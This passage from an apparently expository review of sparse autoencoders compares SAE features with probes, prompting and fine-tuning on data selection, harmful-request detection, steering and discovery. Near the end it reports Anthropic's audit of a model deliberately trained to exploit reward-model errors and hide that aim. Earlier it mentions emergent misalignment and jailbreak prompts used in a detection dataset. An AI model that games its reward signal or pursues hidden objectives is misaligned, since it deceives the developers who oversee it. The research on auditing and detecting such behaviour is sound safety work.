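| GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| SAE features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

For Llama, the SAE method had the best AlpacaEval score, at 0.95 per cent, but that is only about three wins on the 300 questions used. Its leaderboard score was the lowest. For Qwen, the SAE method beat random selection by 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.4 on the leaderboard, but both rival methods had higher AlpacaEval scores.

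Swift and Psounis also report that the method beat training on the full Alpaca collection by 1.59 points on a combined score. This comparison is weak because 100 random examples came within 0.4 points of the full collection on the same score. Most of the collection evidently added little under these conditions, so a method can match the full collection's score without selecting examples well.

The same four latents ranked highest for both collections. Because the formula rewards frequent, steady activity, it may be finding latents that are active on most instructions, which would reveal little about what a model could learn from a particular collection. Choosing examples using five random latents of similar frequency would test this, but the main comparison includes only randomly chosen examples, not examples chosen using random latents. The method also saves less computation than the figure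 of 100 examples suggests, because a 12-billion-parameter model must first process the entire collection. Researchers can offset some of that computation by reusing the selected examples for several models.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the aim is to control what a model learns rather than to reduce the data it needs. Researchers identify directions for unwanted concepts, using an SAE or principal components, and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

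h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model cannot use the removed direction to fit the training examples, so it has to fit them another way. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the edit.

Casademunt and colleagues applied this to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They reported that it cut misaligned answers about tenfold without worsening performance on the training task. This benefit differs from CoCoMix's because the features change which of several possible generalizations the model learns from the same training examples.

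As with other interventions, researchers need to compare the effect of removing a concept's directions with the effect of removing random directions or equally active directions for unrelated concepts. Removing directions of any kind restricts what fine-tuning can change, and a model that has learned less may misbehave less, so researchers also need to check that the model learns the intended task equally well in each case.

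## Evidence that interpretable features are of practical use

Features have practical value when they help with a task that matters outside interpretability research, such as blocking dangerous requests to a chatbot or training a model on fewer tokens, as CoCoMix does. A high description score has practical value only if it leads to a benefit of this kind.

Interpretable features also have to help more than the best simple alternative. If an SAE latent catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests, but an ordinary probe trained on the same examples catches 95 per cent with no more false alarms, the chatbot's developer has no reason to use the latent, however accurate its description is. The feature also has to change what somebody does. A latent that reveals a flaw in a dataset is of little use if the researchers would have found the flaw anyway, or if nobody repairs it.

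### Concreteness and validation

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide people's decisions towards goals outside interpretability, and people would not have made those decisions without the insights.

They rate actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and *validation* is how much evidence they have that it works. The suggestion that a latent "could inform safety research" is low on both. A proposal to delete 400 particular training examples, because a latent suggests they teach the model to flatter its users, is concrete but untested. Retraining the model without those examples and measuring how much it flatters users would test it.

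Researchers should test a method under conditions that resemble real use. Orgad and colleagues ask them to use large models and real data, and to show that the method beats prompting and fine-tuning. The effect should also hold across random seeds, and the method should leave the model's other abilities intact. Researchers should name the people who can act on a result, since a developer can change a model's weights but a doctor can only decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Most interpretability methods also need a model's weights, which the companies with the most capable models often keep private, and this limits who can use the methods.

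Much current research falls short of these criteria. Even at a 2025 academic workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of how other researchers use interpretability papers. It found that most citations were for the papers' ideas rather than for changes to how people train, design or evaluate models.

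Researchers who call for practical evidence do not ask every project to have an immediate use. In 2021, Mor Geva and others described certain layers of language models as memories that match patterns and retrieve associated information. They recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing facts in a model. A strict demand for applications would have counted against the original research. This example is a good reason to tolerate exploratory work, though it doesn't show how to tell in advance which projects will prove useful.

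Orgad and colleagues also see applications as a way to check findings, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. This holds only if the application depends on the finding being true. Concept bottleneck models with meaningless concepts can be nearly as accurate as models with real ones, so accuracy alone does not show that a model's concepts are meaningful.

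### Probes with scarce, noisy or shifted data

Companies already use probes to monitor models, so detecting a known concept is a natural first test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name or front-page headlines by their wording. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe used only 16 or 128 SAE features. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the activation directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

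The researchers expected SAE latents to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe that has to choose among a few concepts should be less likely to fit noise. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation AUC, and uses it on new data. SAE probes are useful to this person if including them among the methods improves the final result.

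With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a practitioner choosing by validation score would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding an option can worsen results because validation scores are noisy. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on new data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 on both, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on new data.

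Poor training data did not give SAE probes an advantage on average. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although a practitioner choosing by validation performance would have picked them for up to 40 tasks in each condition. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because validation labels are unreliable in that case, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

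SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The experiment with small training sets gives direct evidence on whether concept-aligned features reduce the data a learner needs. These latents did not reduce it, but this does not show that alignment is useless in principle, because the two kinds of probe had different information. An SAE's reconstruction loses part of the activation, and the probe then uses only a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

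Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced part of this effect on 60 tasks. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of tasks when they used only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when they used the whole text. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes won on only 8.7 per cent of tasks.

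*Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative. They also tested eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. Newer designs seemed to probe slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

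In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on one practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected a probe based on a few SAE latents to ignore superficial patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar requests.

Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests with harmless instructions. To make the task harder, they added *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also turned some harmful requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent variations that were absent from the training data.

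A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data, but about 20 together could. Those latents also did well on new examples of the familiar kind but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

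Lost information explains some of this. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions could use all the latents at once. It scored 0.002 below the probe on the original activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 below it for unfamiliar ones. Another possible explanation is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE. The dictionary may also represent superficial patterns just as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case sparsity would not make a probe more likely to rely on the relevant ones.

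The ordinary probe was already almost perfect on this task, so the task could show at most that SAEs do about as well. The result matters mainly because it agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found on a much broader set of tasks.

SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. They corrected this and similar formatting differences before running the main comparison. This meets the requirement that a feature change a decision, but the ordinary probe also benefited from the data that an SAE had helped to clean.

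It is less clear whether the SAE was necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written texts. An SAE latent that responded to full stops separated the two classes well, because the machine-written texts were more likely to end with one. The researchers also found this flaw with a logistic regression probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at what activated it most. They point out that SAEs still have one advantage, because an SAE can reveal several separate patterns while an ordinary probe yields one direction for the whole task.

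After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to use them to beat simple methods on even one important task.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents in Gemma 2 models, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it. Methods that learn from examples received 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

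For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any quality makes the whole score zero, which stops a method from succeeding by repeating "bridge" forever.

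The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models. Detection is measured by AUC, and steering by the score from 0 to 2:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes small edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
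| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same SAEs. Using labelled texts to choose a latent, instead of relying on its description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' failure at detection came from bad descriptions or a bad match between latent and concept. But the chosen latents did no better than subtracting one average activation from another, which takes much less compute than training an SAE. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

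Selecting SAE features that were better at detecting concepts did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so the gap between detection and steering is not specific to SAEs. Among the methods that edit activations along a single direction, only ReFT-r1 steered nearly as well as fine-tuning, and it was trained for both steering and detection.

Prompting has an advantage over SAEs in AxBench because developers train these models to follow instructions, and "mention baseball" is an easy one. The comparison is still a fair test of practical value, since anyone who wants a model to mention baseball can ask it to. Steering might be more useful where prompting fails, for example if a user's instructions override the developer's, but AxBench does not test that situation.

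### Later improvements in steering

The *AxBench* scores for SAEs were too low. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger model, using only latents that made the expected words more likely when amplified. The average score rose from 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.140 to 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers, and prompting had scored about 1.07.

Selection explains only part of the improvement. In their experiment, SAE steering scored 0.293 and 0.387 before they removed any latents, so about three-quarters of the improvement at the second layer came from other differences in procedure. Removing latents also removes the concepts attached to them, so the higher averages cover an easier set of concepts than the 500 on which Wu and colleagues scored the other methods. A user who wanted one of the discarded concepts would still need another way to steer.

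In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users label their own questions with tags such as "baseball". For each forum, they looked for latents that were active in posts with a particular tag and inactive in the rest, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

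With these labels, SAE steering roughly matched the published LoRA scores on several forums. A check using 100 random latents with their original descriptions produced scores about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported. Also requiring that a latent affect the output made only a modest difference. These results suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the original failure. However, the new labels were also simpler than the original concepts, and prompting, the strongest simple alternative, improved with them too and still scored higher than SAE steering.

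Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and do not recommend it for products. They see it mainly as a way for researchers to check labels. Their labels also require a tagged dataset, so they lose one attraction of SAEs, which is that nobody needs to label anything in advance. The best way to choose latents is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual approach of picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best one for steering, and that other latents pointing in similar directions often work about as well.

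### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If interpretability made features useful, SAEs with better description scores should also steer models better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 50 to 820). They gave each SAE an average description score from SAEBench's test and an average steering score from the AxBench procedure.

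They compared the two rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose four SAEs have interpretability scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and steering scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of SAEs, five are in the same order on both measures and one, the first and second SAEs, is in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

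For the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The description score is therefore a poor guide to choosing an SAE for steering.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and turned slightly negative at an L0 of about 520. The negative value could easily be due to chance, since there were only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity. τ also varied across the three models, from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

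Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no effect on the output were obscuring the relationship, so they looked for latents that strongly change the model's next prediction. They amplified each latent and measured the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum covers the k most probable next tokens and p is each token's probability. If k = 2 and the top two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, C is 0.69. If amplifying a latent changes them to 0.9 and 0.05, C becomes 1.55. The method favours latents that cause a large change in either direction, whatever the tokens mean. Wang and colleagues report that steering scores were on average 52.5 per cent higher than with the selection method of Arad and colleagues. They tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so some of the gain may come from picking the luckiest group.

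After this selection, τ fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because, according to their outline of the procedure, they compared interpretability with how much each SAE gained from selection, not with how well it steered afterwards. An SAE that already steered well may have had less to gain. The interpretability score is also an average over the whole SAE, so the result does not show that the best individual latents are hard to interpret. It agrees with the results for individual latents in vision models, where a good label was only slightly more common among latents that steered as the label predicted.

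### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all these comparisons, the researchers named the concept first and then looked for a latent to match it. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has named in advance. For example, a newspaper editor may want to know what makes readers click on a headline. A probe for "surprise" cannot help until someone suspects that surprise matters.

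They describe a procedure for *hypothesis generation* that Rajiv Movva and others published in 2025:

1. Convert each headline into a vector with a text-embedding model, and train an SAE on the vectors.
2. Select the latents that best predict how many people clicked.
3. Have a language model describe the selected latents, which gives hypotheses such as "headlines that ask a question get more clicks".
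4. Label headlines for the described concept directly, without using the latent, and test whether the concept predicts clicks.

The final test should be run on headlines that were not used to select the latents, since some latents in a large dictionary will predict clicks by chance. Errors in a latent also matter less when the test uses its description rather than the latent itself. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines phrased as questions would be a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis.

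According to Peng and colleagues, this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, or counting words and phrases. It also did better than selecting directly from the dimensions of the text embedding, which shows that the SAE contributed something. People rated its hypotheses as more helpful. These results are among the better evidence for practical value because they compare the procedure with real alternatives on a task outside interpretability. It would also be useful to compare it with an SAE that has a frozen random encoder, since the latents of such an SAE can also have descriptions that score well.

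Success at this task does not show that the latents are real features of the embedding model, because the hypotheses are about headlines and readers, and their truth does not depend on what the model represents. This is an advantage for the editor, who can find out whether questions in headlines attract clicks without settling which features are real.

The same approach can reveal problems in training data. Movva and others applied it to records of which chatbot answers people preferred, which developers use to train models. They found, among other patterns, high ratings for toxic answers and low ratings for answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. On the scales that Orgad and colleagues propose, this leads to a concrete action, correcting the data. Validating it would mean training a model on the corrected data and checking that it behaves better.

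Researchers can also make discoveries about the model itself. Jack Lindsey and others used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended in "grab it", and a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions supported this explanation. Nobody could have designed a probe for this question beforehand, but the finding has not yet changed a decision outside interpretability.

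The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most published results, but it does not show whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. The question marks and full stops in the flawed datasets were also unknown concepts, and an ordinary probe was enough to find the full stops. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs must fail on known concepts, and they cite improvements such as those of Arad and colleagues.

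In science, a discovery made with a model counts for more when someone confirms it without relying on the model. Researchers have trained SAEs on models of proteins and found features that predict properties such as resistance to heat. Peng and colleagues present these as hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function, which laboratory experiments would have to test. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 chess study that went further by including a check outside the network. Lisa Schut and others used concept vectors, directions in a network's activations, to find new chess concepts that human players could then learn. Concept vectors need not come from an SAE, however.

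### Audits of models with a planted objective

Safety researchers want to find out whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend. They normally cannot check their findings, because nobody knows what aims the model has. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic got around this by deliberately giving a model an aim. They trained a language model on information about errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The resulting model tended to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

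Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. It had no SAE, but it also had no access to the model's weights or training data, so its failure does not show that the other teams succeeded because of the SAE.

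*Semantic search*, a simpler method that finds texts by their meaning rather than their exact words, was a strong competitor on the training data without using an SAE. SAEs had earlier been used successfully to remove gender bias from a profession classifier, but simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

The way the researchers planted the objective may have favoured semantic search. The training data contained texts about errors in reward models, so an auditor could find a description of the objective by searching for suspicious topics. If a model developed an unwanted aim by itself, there might be no such texts, and an auditor would have to rely on the model's behaviour and internal activity. A better test of SAEs would plant an objective through rewards alone, give every team the same weights and data, and give SAEs to only half the teams.
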